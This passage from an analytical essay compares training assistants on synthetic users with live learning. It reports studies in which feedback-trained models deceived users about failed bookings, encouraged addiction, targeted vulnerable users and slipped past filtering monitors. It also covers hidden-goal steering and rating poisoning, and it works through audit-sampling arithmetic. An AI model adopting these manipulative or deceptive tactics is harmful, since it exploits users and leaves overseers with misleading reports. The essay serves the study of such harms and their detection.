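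Keeping simulators crude wouldn't protect people much. El and Zou's personas were very crude, and real people still seemed to prefer the resulting advertisements. Grounding a simulator in real people's behaviour doesn't require a giant collection of records either. Li and Yin's network needed decisions from only 272 people, although it modelled a much simpler task than a conversation.

Simulators are also getting more convincing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained one by rewarding replies that a judge model couldn't tell from a particular person's own. They then showed people someone's earlier messages and two possible next ones, and asked which was real. People picked the simulator's message 57% of the time in conversations with chatbots and 50% of the time, the same as guessing, in Reddit discussions.

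The 57% is an odd success because it means the simulator seemed more human than the real people did. The researchers had seen a version of this problem during training and limited the reward so that the simulator wouldn't learn to do this. A simulator that writes perfectly natural messages could also still buy unlike a real customer, falling for a false deadline far too often or never. To find out, its developers would have to compare its purchases with those of real people who saw the same deadline.

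### From paid experiments to everyday life

All these human tests used recruited participants, who had a reason to read what was in front of them. Even if every result so far is correct, the strategies may work much less well in ordinary life, where people are busy and can ignore a chatbot.

There is strong laboratory evidence that AI can persuade real people. The best comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the political experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Conversations typically took 14 minutes. The AI systems moved people about 14 points further than a chat about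 a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, four of them former world champions, moved people 8.3 points after hours of paid preparation.

The AI also increased charitable donations. People who had received a £1 bonus could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI about donating gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had talked about something else. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by 6.6 pence.

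The researchers instructed commercial models to supply information and didn't train them on synthetic users. Their experiments therefore show how far conversation can move people, but not that training on simulated users would produce the most persuasive strategies. A manipulator might not need an elaborate search for strategies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study with nearly 77,000 participants, found that fine-tuning can make very small models as persuasive as huge proprietary ones, according to the University of Oxford.

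The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and people were almost no more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false. This is only a correlation, but it bears on El and Zou's invented silicone, because customers who can't spot a made-up detail won't penalize the assistant for it.

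The effects largely faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

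Hackenburg and colleagues give more reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. Their participants had signed up for paid research, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. A campaign's effect also tends to depend more on how many people it reaches than on how persuasive each message is. If a chatbot contacted 100,000 voters and 2% of them stayed for a full conversation, a shift of 12.9 points among those 2,000 would average about a quarter of a point across everyone contacted, and about 0.04 points ten months later.

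This is a good argument against panic about political chatbots, but it applies less well to a shop. A customer who opens the chat to buy a kettle has come to the assistant herself, and it doesn't need to hold her attention for long. She also decides within minutes, so the shop's takings don't suffer if the effect fades later. The bank's field experiments with digital twins had their limits, but slightly more customers did accept its offers.

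A companion app has an advantage over a campaign that gets only a few minutes of a voter's time. Its users come back daily, so an effect that would otherwise fade in months may not fade at all. They also have an existing relationship with the app, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were talking to strangers. The researchers note that messages within such a relationship can be unusually effective.

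Differences between synthetic and real users probably matter more for offline optimization than for live learning. Synthetic customers read every message to the end unless a developer programs them not to. A policy trained on them might learn to list dozens of facts about a kettle, when real customers would leave after a few. An assistant that learns live would lose those sales during training and adapt. But developers can fix this weakness fairly easily, because any shop with a chat window has records of when people stop replying.

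### An experiment with consent

None of these studies trained a sales assistant on synthetic customers and then measured whether manipulative tactics were what made real customers buy. A team could do that with volunteers. It would take one language model and one reward, a completed sale, and prepare five assistants:

1. one without any sales training
2. one trained on role-played customers
3. one trained on a grounded simulator
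4. one trained in small steps on conversations with other volunteers
5. a copy of the third whose false claims, invented deadlines and emotional pressure another program removes before the customer sees them

Each volunteer would receive £20 and, after talking to one of the assistants, could keep it or spend some of it on a real product. The team would warn volunteers beforehand that the assistant might mislead them. Afterwards, the team would explain exactly what the assistant had done and let them undo any purchase.

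El and Zou's study lacks the comparison between the third and fifth assistants. If the third sells more, manipulation has transferred from synthetic customers to real ones. If they sell equally well, the search has found some effective, honest sales techniques and a few tricks that work only on programs. El and Zou suggest repeating their training with real people, because real people know things that aren't in the text and can punish a fabrication. The fourth assistant would test that idea. The team should also run every assistant on the simulators to see what share of each effect carries over to people.

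To find out what happened to the volunteers' autonomy, the team would need to count sales, but also ask the volunteers what they believed about the product and compare their answers with the catalogue. The number who undo their purchase after the explanation would be even more informative. Susser and colleagues hold that autonomous people can endorse their reasons on reflection, and a customer who wants her money back once she knows how the assistant persuaded her evidently doesn't endorse her reasons for buying.

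The experiment is affordable. If 20% of volunteers buy from one assistant and 25% from another, the sample-size formula gives about 1,100 people per assistant, or 5,600 in all, plus the people who help train the fourth. That is fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. If manipulation adds only two percentage points, from 23% to 25%, the team would need about 7,300 people for each assistant in that comparison, which is expensive but feasible.

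People who expect tricks are harder to trick, so asking for consent would tend to make the experiment underestimate somewhat what the same assistant could do to unsuspecting customers. The team could reduce this bias by telling volunteers, truthfully, that some of the assistants are honest. A harder problem is that the team would probably have to exclude people who are bereaved, confused or in debt for their own protection, and an estimate from ordinary volunteers is least reliable for those customers.

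## With the same reward, how many people does each method harm?

In that experiment, every trained assistant would have the same reward, a completed sale. That reward would arguably matter more than whether an assistant had practised on volunteers or on programs. If a company rewards its assistant for thumbs-up ratings, and some people give a thumbs-up to whoever agrees with them, the assistant will learn to agree with them in either setting. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimized for people's well-being, describes sycophancy as a predictable result of rewarding short-term approval. That argument applies whether the approval comes from real people or from programs.

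### Training a model to get a thumbs-up

The main evidence for this view comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and trained it to please simulated users. They built four environments:

| Environment | The situation | What the model learned |
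| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-talk | A user wants approval for giving in to a habit such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the user |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants a booking, but the booking system returns an error that the user can't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication | To leave out the risks |
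| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations for these environments. In each training round, the current model talks to simulated users, and a model playing the user rates every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. Training makes answers like the best-rated ones more likely and answers like the worst-rated ones less likely, and the next round starts from the updated model. A company could run the same loop with real users by releasing each version to its customers and collecting their ratings. Williams and colleagues mention both options and trace the problem to the imperfect feedback rather than the training method.

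The model behaved well in nearly all of these situations at first, but learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. One simulated user was a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards who was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more. The trained model called her plan clever, advised her to keep an eye on the inventory, and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

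In these runs, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win a good rating. This is realistic for bookings, where customers can't see a hidden error, but many people who talk about an addiction want honest advice. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users gameable. The model could read notes on each user, and the notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users and kept giving the rest sensible advice. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training.

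In the peer-reviewed 2025 version, Williams and colleagues worded this result more cautiously and added that it depends partly on how easily the model can recognize vulnerable users. In one follow-up, half of the users were gameable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was enough for the model to learn to target people who liked red. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and, because it sometimes misidentified people, in 20% of those with everyone else.

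The users who asked these models about drugs were all synthetic. The researchers say that running the loop on real users would have been very costly and might have been unethical, so they used synthetic users to expose a danger of learning from real ones. This is one of the best arguments for simulation, but the results don't show how often real people would reward such answers. The researchers concede that some of the setup is unrealistic. For example, the booking tool consistently failed, and users who took the harmful action in action-advice had a good experience. They argue that a small minority of gameable users is enough for the problem to arise.

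Real conversations suggest that such a minority exists. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential for what the researchers call disempowerment, such as leaving users with false beliefs or making decisions for them that don't reflect their values. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than usual. The researchers mostly measured potential, not actual harm, and people who leave ratings may be unusual. But a company that trained on those thumbs-ups would be rewarding conversations with the potential to disempower users.

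Stored human ratings can have a similar effect. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained models on ratings that 1,500 people had given two years earlier, then had 530 of the same people compare models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the trained models, which were also more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. So training on approval encouraged sycophancy whether the approval came from programs or from stored ratings, and OpenAI thinks live users' ratings probably made ChatGPT more sycophantic in 2025.

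### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This barely reduced the harm in therapy-talk, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. One simulated user wanted a pass for a film festival and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. When the booking system failed, the model didn't mention the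 error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

The researchers had told the filtering model that users couldn't see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it still missed much of this deception. The talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) compares the problem to whack-a-mole. Developers remove one form of manipulation, but training still rewards manipulation, so another form appears that is harder to spot.

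A company could apply either remedy to live conversations too, so their limits don't favour one training method over the other.

### The same reward with different users

Later work suggests that the choice of users also matters. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small Qwen model to be empathetic. The reward was a score for how the simulated user felt at the end of the conversation. The main runs all used this same reward and differed only in the share of users, from none to half, who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

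The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. Before training, the model cleared about 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left that figure about the same, and it rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers among the users. The original training pool had 24.6% of such users, which implies a rise of roughly 8 to 11 points. If 100,000 people who were in the wrong consulted a model trained on that pool, it would wrongly reassure 8,000 to 11,000 more of them than the untrained model would.

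This model had no information about which users wanted validation, so it became more lenient with everybody. Asking for honesty hardly helped people who were at fault. Leniency rose 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model again targeted validation-seekers, clearing them at least 96% of the time whether or not they were at fault. It was stricter with people who had other goals.

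The same reward formula therefore left one model as candid as before and made another flatter its users. Users' reactions can fairly be counted as part of the reward, so it matters where a model is trained. Developers can choose their synthetic users, whereas a company that trains its model on live users has to take the customers it has. Developers still have to know what to leave out, though. Zhang and colleagues describe the mix of users as a setting that goes unreported, and the penalties they tried adding to the reward worked in some runs and not in others.

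A goal can also do harm without any training towards it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models with hidden instructions to steer customers towards an option that the model didn't otherwise recommend. In the paper's example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight must choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With it, the model cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, so a model's earlier training can override such a goal.

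There are two more reasons not to attribute all the harm to the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) notes that most evidence on why training from human feedback increases sycophancy is observational, and often can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that a model can become misaligned when it is trained repeatedly on its own output, even if that output is harmless. One of its experiments continuously updates a model on feedback from simulated users who accept refusals as valid answers. If this is right, frequent updates are a risk in themselves, and live learning usually involves more of them.

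### A model of harm with invented numbers

Companies can pursue the same reward by either method. Chai rewarded longer conversations with real users, and *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator, built from large-scale logs, that predicts people's engagement so that training can use the predictions. Suppose, then, that two companies use the same manipulative reward, and one learns live while the other trains offline. A simple formula gives the harm each one does:

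$$\text{harm} = \text{people per day} \times \text{days until withdrawal} \times \text{average effect}$$

These numbers are invented to show what the comparison depends on. Each assistant talks to 100,000 people a day. The finished strategy has an effect of 10 percentage points, meaning that it manipulates 10 in every 100 people into a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. With live learning, the effect rises linearly to this level over 20 days, while the offline strategy has its full effect from the first day.

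If both companies withdraw the strategy after 10 days, the offline one has changed 100,000 decisions (100,000 × 10 × 0.10). The live one has reached an effect of 5 points by then and averaged 2.5, so it has changed 25,000. In general, with $N$ people a day, a final effect $E$, a learning period of $T$ days and withdrawal after $D$ days,

$$H_{\text{offline}} = NED \qquad H_{\text{live}} = \begin{cases} NED^2/2T & \text{if } D \le T \\ NE(D - T/2) & \text{if } D > T \end{cases}$$

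The offline company's one advantage is that it can test a finished strategy before anyone encounters it. The live company has no finished strategy to test at release. If a test catches a share $c$ of manipulative strategies and the company drops every one it catches, the expected offline harm falls to $(1-c)H_{\text{offline}}$. The two methods then cause equal expected harm when $c = 1 - H_{\text{live}}/H_{\text{offline}}$.

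| Days until withdrawal | Decisions changed, live | Decisions changed, offline | Share the test must catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 75% |
| 20 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 50% |
| 60 | 500,000 | 600,000 | 17% |
| 365 | 3,550,000 | 3,650,000 | 3% |

From day 20, both strategies change 10,000 decisions a day, so the gap between their totals stays at 100,000. The training method matters a lot if someone stops the manipulation within a week or two, but hardly at all if it runs for a year.

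This supports the view that the reward matters more, at least for strategies that last. Over 60 days, switching from offline to live training prevents 100,000 changed decisions, while a better reward that halves the offline strategy's effect prevents 300,000. Over 10 days, switching prevents more changed decisions than the better reward does, 75,000 compared with 50,000.

The 75% figure also assumes that a company gives up when its strategy fails the test, whereas a real company would probably train again and submit another. Suppose that nine out of ten strategies it produces are manipulative, the test passes every honest one, and the company keeps submitting strategies until one passes. If the test catches 75% of manipulative strategies, there is a 69% chance that the one the company releases is manipulative. To match the live company over 10 days, the test would have to catch about 96%.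 Even that figure is optimistic if the company uses the test results in training, since filtering led Williams and colleagues' booking assistant to learn a kind of manipulation that their filter often missed.

Ten points is a round number, but laboratory effects can be larger. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden objective multiplied the odds of people choosing the inferior option by five to eight. If 20% of people would have chosen it anyway, multiplying the odds by five raises that to about 56%. The participants still rated these advisers as helpful. The effect could be far smaller among ordinary customers.

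Counting manipulative messages is a poor way to estimate how many people each method harms. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model manipulates separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour, in experiments on public policy, finance and health. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 people in which the frequency of manipulation did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

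### What makes a company notice

The comparison so far assumes that both companies withdraw their strategies on the same day. That is realistic if the trigger, such as a quarterly audit or an employee talking to a journalist, doesn't depend on how quickly the strategy developed. In that case, live learning does less harm unless the offline company has a good enough test.

A gradual change may take longer to notice, though. If the company that trained offline replaces an honest assistant with a manipulative one overnight, refunds and complaints jump, and the company might withdraw the new assistant after 10 days. If the live company's assistant gets slightly worse every day, nobody may react until day 30. Live learning then changes 200,000 decisions and the offline strategy 100,000, even though the offline company ran no test. In this example, live learning does more harm if the live company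 takes more than 20 days to notice.

A company might also act once it has received a certain number of complaints. If complaints are proportional to changed decisions, and it takes 100,000 changed decisions to produce that many complaints, the offline strategy lasts 10 days and the live one 20, but both do the same harm.

How many people each method harms depends less on how fast it learns than on what alerts the company to the harm. There is little evidence on this. OpenAI noticed the problem with its flattering ChatGPT update within days of a sudden release. Sharma and colleagues found a slower change: moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't tell whether the models had changed, or the users, or which users left ratings, so gradual changes are hard to interpret even for researchers looking for them.

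Even the argument that a sudden change would quickly raise an alarm is strong only when the offline strategy replaces an existing assistant, because a shop's first assistant has no earlier complaint figures to compare with.

### Better transfer and bigger searches

Under the model's assumptions, a strategy learned in a simulator works as well on real people as one learned from them, and both methods find equally strong strategies. But measurements of how well strategies transfer to people vary widely, and a simulator allows a much larger search. If the larger search makes the strategy $s$ times as strong in simulation, and a fraction $\tau$ of its effect carries over to people, the offline harm is multiplied by $s\tau$.

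When sales across wordings followed a bell curve, the best of 10,000 wordings gained about two and a half times as much as the best of ten, so $s = 2.5$ is a reasonable value to try. A transfer of 75% is close to what Dezfouli and colleagues measured in their choice task, and 25% represents a poor simulator.

| Search advantage | Transfer | Real effect of the offline strategy | Share the test must catch, 10 days | Share the test must catch, 60 days |
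| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 10 points | 75% | 17% |
| None | 75% | 7.5 points | 67% | No test needed |
| None | 25% | 2.5 points | No test needed | No test needed |
| 2.5 times | 75% | 18.75 points | 87% | 56% |
| 2.5 times | 25% | 6.25 points | 60% | No test needed |

Poor transfer makes offline training look safe, especially over a longer period. Over 60 days, an offline strategy with no search advantage does less harm than live learning when its transfer is below 83%. But this safety depends on the company having a bad simulator, which it has strong commercial reasons to improve.

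Critics of synthetic users worry about the row with a large search and good transfer, which may also be the hardest to achieve. A larger search has more chances to exploit flaws in the simulator, so $\tau$ will tend to fall as $s$ rises. The exception would be a rare trick that only a large search is likely to find and that exploits a weakness real people have. In that case, the two methods would lead to different strategies.

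### What the model leaves out

The model counts only changed decisions, so it gives no weight to experimenting on people without their consent. In the 10-day case, the live company experiments on people in a million conversations and changes 25,000 decisions, while the offline company experiments on nobody and changes 100,000. The two methods do equal harm if each unconsented trial counts as 0.075, or about a thirteenth, of a manipulated decision. Anyone who thinks being an unwitting subject is worse than that should prefer the offline company here, even without a test. People will disagree about how much weight a trial deserves, but it should surely be lower for an honest comparison of kettles than for a chatbot that probes people's loneliness.

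An average effect also doesn't show who is affected. Suppose a strategy targets the 2% of users who are vulnerable and succeeds with all of them. It changes 2,000 decisions a day, an average effect of 2 points, so by the formula it is a fifth as harmful as the original strategy. But persuading 2,000 recovering addicts to relapse is far worse than selling 10,000 people a kettle they didn't want. The company might also take months to notice, whichever way it had trained the assistant, because the overall figures would hardly change.

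Live learning also lets outsiders influence what a system learns after release, which they can't do to a frozen policy. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small number of malicious ratings, from users with no special access, can get a model to spread false information to everyone else. A competitor or political group could therefore do harm through a company's system even if the company's own reward was harmless. Someone could also tamper with the logs used to build a grounded simulator, but the company would have a chance to examine the finished product before release.

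Finally, some harm remains after the company withdraws the strategy. A shop can refund a kettle, but it is much harder to make up for a relapse, a changed vote or a missed dose of medicine after an organ transplant. When harm can't be undone, detecting it quickly helps less and preventing the first cases matters more. On its first day, the offline strategy changes 10,000 decisions, about 40 times as many as the live one, which changes about 250. A company that trains offline for such a setting therefore needs a very good test before release.

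## What can be inspected and stopped under each method

A test before release is only as good as the evidence the tester can get. Training on synthetic users and learning from real ones leave developers, auditors and customers with different things to examine. In this comparison, an auditor is anyone outside the company whom it allows in. (Whether the law can make it do so is a separate matter.)

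| What can be examined | Offline: by whom and when | Offline: what they miss | Live: by whom and when | Live: what they miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | Developers and auditors, before training | Tricks that raise the reward without breaking its rules | Developers and auditors, at any time | The same tricks, and why real customers reacted as they did |
| User population | Developers, who chose it, before training | Kinds of people nobody thought to simulate | The company, from customer records | Anything customers haven't disclosed, such as a bereavement |
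| Transcripts | Developers and auditors, all of them, during and after training | How real people would have reacted | The company, within privacy limits; each customer sees only her own | Patterns across many customers or many months |
| Policy | Developers and auditors before release, anyone with access afterwards | Behaviour that only real customers bring out | The company at each update, anyone with access in between | Whatever the next update changes |

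The reward is the easiest thing to inspect under either method. If a shop rewards its assistant only for completed sales, an auditor can predict trouble without reading any conversations. But the reward also depends on how users react. With synthetic users, an auditor can examine the program that produces those reactions and rerun it with different settings, which is impossible with real customers.

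### Complete records of simulated conversations

A company that trains offline can keep every conversation, including all the failures. This doesn't compromise anyone's privacy unless a grounded simulator repeats personal details from the records it was fitted to. If the finished assistant invents deadlines, developers can find the first one, see how much simulated sales rose afterwards, and check what else the policy learned at the same time.

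They can also measure what a simulated customer believes before and after each message, as Abdulhai and colleagues did with house buyers.

When a policy is frozen, a reviewer can run the same conversation twice and change one fact. In the first version, the customer wants a kettle for her new flat, and in the second, she is replacing one that her late husband bought. If the assistant compares running costs in the first and talks about companionship in the second, the reviewer has caught it targeting the bereaved, without guessing beforehand what the targeting would look like. Somebody else can repeat the test on the same policy a month later and check the result.

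A company whose assistant learns from real customers as it serves them can also test a copy of the current version on synthetic customers. However, the result applies only to that version, and real customers may be talking to a newer one before the reviewer has finished.

The main weakness of offline testing is that a test on the training simulator shares the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulated customers never mind being asked about a dead husband. The policy learns to ask, simulated sales rise, and in the final test the customers again seem content. A second simulator helps only if it has different errors. Suh and colleagues' results suggest this is hard to arrange, since their grounded simulator gave higher scores to an assistant that real people didn't find any better.

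The other weakness is that customers, journalists and independent researchers cannot try the assistant until it is released. Until then, all the evidence belongs to a company that wants to launch its product, and even an invited auditor depends on the records the company chose to keep. After release, outsiders can test a frozen policy themselves, and their findings stay valid for as long as the company keeps using it.

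That holds only if the rest of the product stays the same. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that memory settings, standing instructions and objectives can change what a fixed model does. They want providers to report the configuration tested. A shop could invalidate last month's audit by telling the assistant to clear old stock by Friday, even if its policy stayed frozen.

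### Control groups, complaints and rollback

Live learning supplies evidence that no simulator can, such as real refunds and complaints. A control group helps the company tell whether a change came from the assistant or from the Christmas season. If something goes wrong, the company can restore an earlier version. A company with a frozen policy can also use all of these, but only once its product is on sale.

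Slow changes are hard to distinguish from noise, though. Suppose a shop makes 1,000 sales a week and normally refunds 50 of them. In most weeks, that number will vary by up to about 14 either way by chance alone. Suppose also that the assistant gets slightly pushier with each update, so that each week has one more refund than the last. The weekly figure stays within its normal range until about week 14. If the shop adds up the excess refunds since the start, it can expect to see the problem around week nine. But it has to know that 50 was normal and that nothing else has changed, which is why it needs the control group.

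Rollback is also harder when an assistant updates frequently. OpenAI could undo ChatGPT's flattering update in about a day because there was an obvious previous version to restore. An assistant that updates every five hours has no obvious version to go back to. If a manipulative strategy developed over 20 days, the company has to go back about three weeks and loses every legitimate improvement made since. Switching off the learning doesn't remove what the assistant has already learned. If the company restores an old version and resumes learning with the same reward, the same strategy may well return.

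Anyone can inspect a public post, as Li and colleagues observe, but a conversation tailored to one person is visible mainly to that person and the provider. Even she may not see the profile the system has stored about her or the objective it is pursuing.

One way around this is to have an AI system do the reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to find patterns across millions of conversations. AI models read the conversations and summarize them in groups, so staff don't have to read the originals. Sharma and colleagues used the tool to study conversations with Claude. One summary described users who, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, had the assistant write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending them.

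This shows that a company can supervise a very large live service without employees reading about users' romantic relationships. But privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not follow one person across conversations. Staff who see only summaries also depend on the summarizing model to detect tricks in the transcripts.

Some harm may be visible only across conversations. Li and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over several weeks the assistant learns which explanations she accepts and keeps offering them. A reviewer who sampled single answers would approve them all. To catch the pattern, the company would have to keep and analyse her history, and Li and colleagues warn that such monitoring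 must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. Developers can follow a synthetic user for a simulated year without monitoring a real person. This would show them how the assistant behaves over that time, but not how it affects people.

### How many transcripts a reviewer must read

Suppose an assistant uses a manipulative strategy on the 2% of customers who seem vulnerable, and only in a tenth of its conversations with them. If every customer has the same number of conversations, the strategy appears in a fraction $q = 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.002$ of them, or one in 500. The chance that a reviewer who reads $n$ random transcripts will see at least one case is

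$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx 1{,}500$$

At three minutes per transcript, that is 75 hours of reading. If the reviewer instead runs the assistant on synthetic customers of the vulnerable type, and the assistant treats them as it treats real ones, $q$ rises to 0.10 and 29 conversations are enough, which take under an hour and a half to read.

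Both figures assume that the reviewer recognizes the strategy every time. If she recognizes it half the time, she needs about 3,000 random transcripts or 59 simulated ones. She may also want more than one case, since a single one is easy to dismiss as a fluke. For a 95% chance of finding at least five, she would need about 4,600 random transcripts or 89 simulated ones, again assuming she recognizes the strategy every time.

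A reviewer who finds no manipulation in 1,500 transcripts has not proved that the model is safe. If the model manipulated users in one of every 500 conversations, she would still find nothing about one time in 20. At 100,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean 200 manipulated conversations.

The small number of conversations with synthetic customers is enough only if the reviewer knows which type to simulate. If she tries 51 types, with 29 conversations each, she has to read nearly as much as someone who samples real transcripts at random. If she describes customers by ten yes-or-no traits and tries every combination, she has to read almost 30,000 conversations across 1,024 types. Even then she could miss the trait that matters. Few reviewers would think of simulating people by favourite colour, yet Williams and colleagues' model learned to target users who liked red. A random sample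 of real conversations includes such people even if no one thinks to look for them.

Live learning makes random sampling harder, because an audit covers only the versions that produced the transcripts. If the model updates every five hours, a week's sample of 1,500 transcripts contains roughly 45 from each of about 34 versions. If only the newest version uses the strategy, the reviewer has about a 9% chance of seeing it. With a frozen policy, all 1,500 transcripts come from the same assistant, and the next month's sample adds more evidence about it.

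An AI judge could read every conversation first. Suppose it catches 90% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 180 of the 200 manipulative ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. A person reading the flagged conversations would find about one manipulative conversation in every seven, instead of one in 500. That leaves the person much less to read, but it depends on the judge recognizing the manipulative strategy, which Williams and colleagues' filter often failed to do.

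### Current tests for manipulation

CogManip, the benchmark by Yue and colleagues, uses language models at almost every step. In each of 1,000 scenarios, GPT-4o plays a user with a difficult decision and the model being tested plays an assistant for four turns. The assistant receives a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and must write out its private reasoning before each reply. GPT-4o then reads the reasoning and the replies and scores each of the fifteen manipulation tactics from 0 to 10.

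Of the 13 models tested, four (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other nine. GPT-5.4, which ranks alongside those four in general ability, was in the lower group, so capable models don't have to be manipulative. Flattery was among the most common tactics, but fabrication and false claims of authority, which were rare, were associated with much steeper falls in the user's resistance.

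That last finding is weaker than it looks. The same judge also scored the user's "resistance", and the simulated user had instructions to waver 30 to 60% of the time when the assistant hit a weak spot. The judge also had instructions to give points for even faint signs of manipulation, which probably inflates the totals. Yue and colleagues had people score 1,680 of the conversations, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.459. That is enough to separate much worse models from better ones, but not to certify one assistant as safe.

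A shop that wants to run CogManip on its own assistant should probably leave out the hidden goal. The test measures what a model does when someone tells it to steer the user, but the worry is that a trained sales policy will steer customers without being told to.

The most informative test so far used real people. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro in the United States, Britain and India. They randomly divided participants into three groups of about the same size. One group read cards with one-sided arguments. The other two talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups, and not to deceive anyone or invent facts with the other.

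The researchers recorded what participants did as well as what they said they believed. Participants could, for example, sign a petition or give up part of their bonus to support a campaign the researchers had made up. Afterwards the researchers told them the truth in a video and a written explanation, and required them to take a quiz to check that they had understood.

An AI judge looked for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. On public policy, both versions of Gemini generally influenced people more than the cards did, and the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, but they were associated with less change in people's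 beliefs and behaviour. Maligning opponents was associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons.

A reviewer who counts manipulative phrases may therefore flag clumsy appeals to fear that put people off and approve a smoother conversation that changes their minds. Counting such phrases is still worthwhile if, as Susser and colleagues argue, manipulation wrongs people even when the outcome is good.

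The researchers also found a higher rate of manipulative cues in conversations generated with simulated participants than in those with real ones, whether or not Gemini was instructed to manipulate. They think this is because the two kinds of participant behave differently. If this pattern is general, synthetic users can help reviewers provoke manipulation, but they are a poor guide to how often customers will encounter it.

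Human tests also have limits. In 22 of 24 comparisons, results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States, so findings from British volunteers may not apply to Indian customers. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the research, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in a controlled experiment doesn't necessarily predict what people do in the real world. The company has published the materials needed to repeat the studies, so a shop or an auditor could adapt them. It has also added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to the framework it uses to track dangerous capabilities in its models.

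### What users notice for themselves

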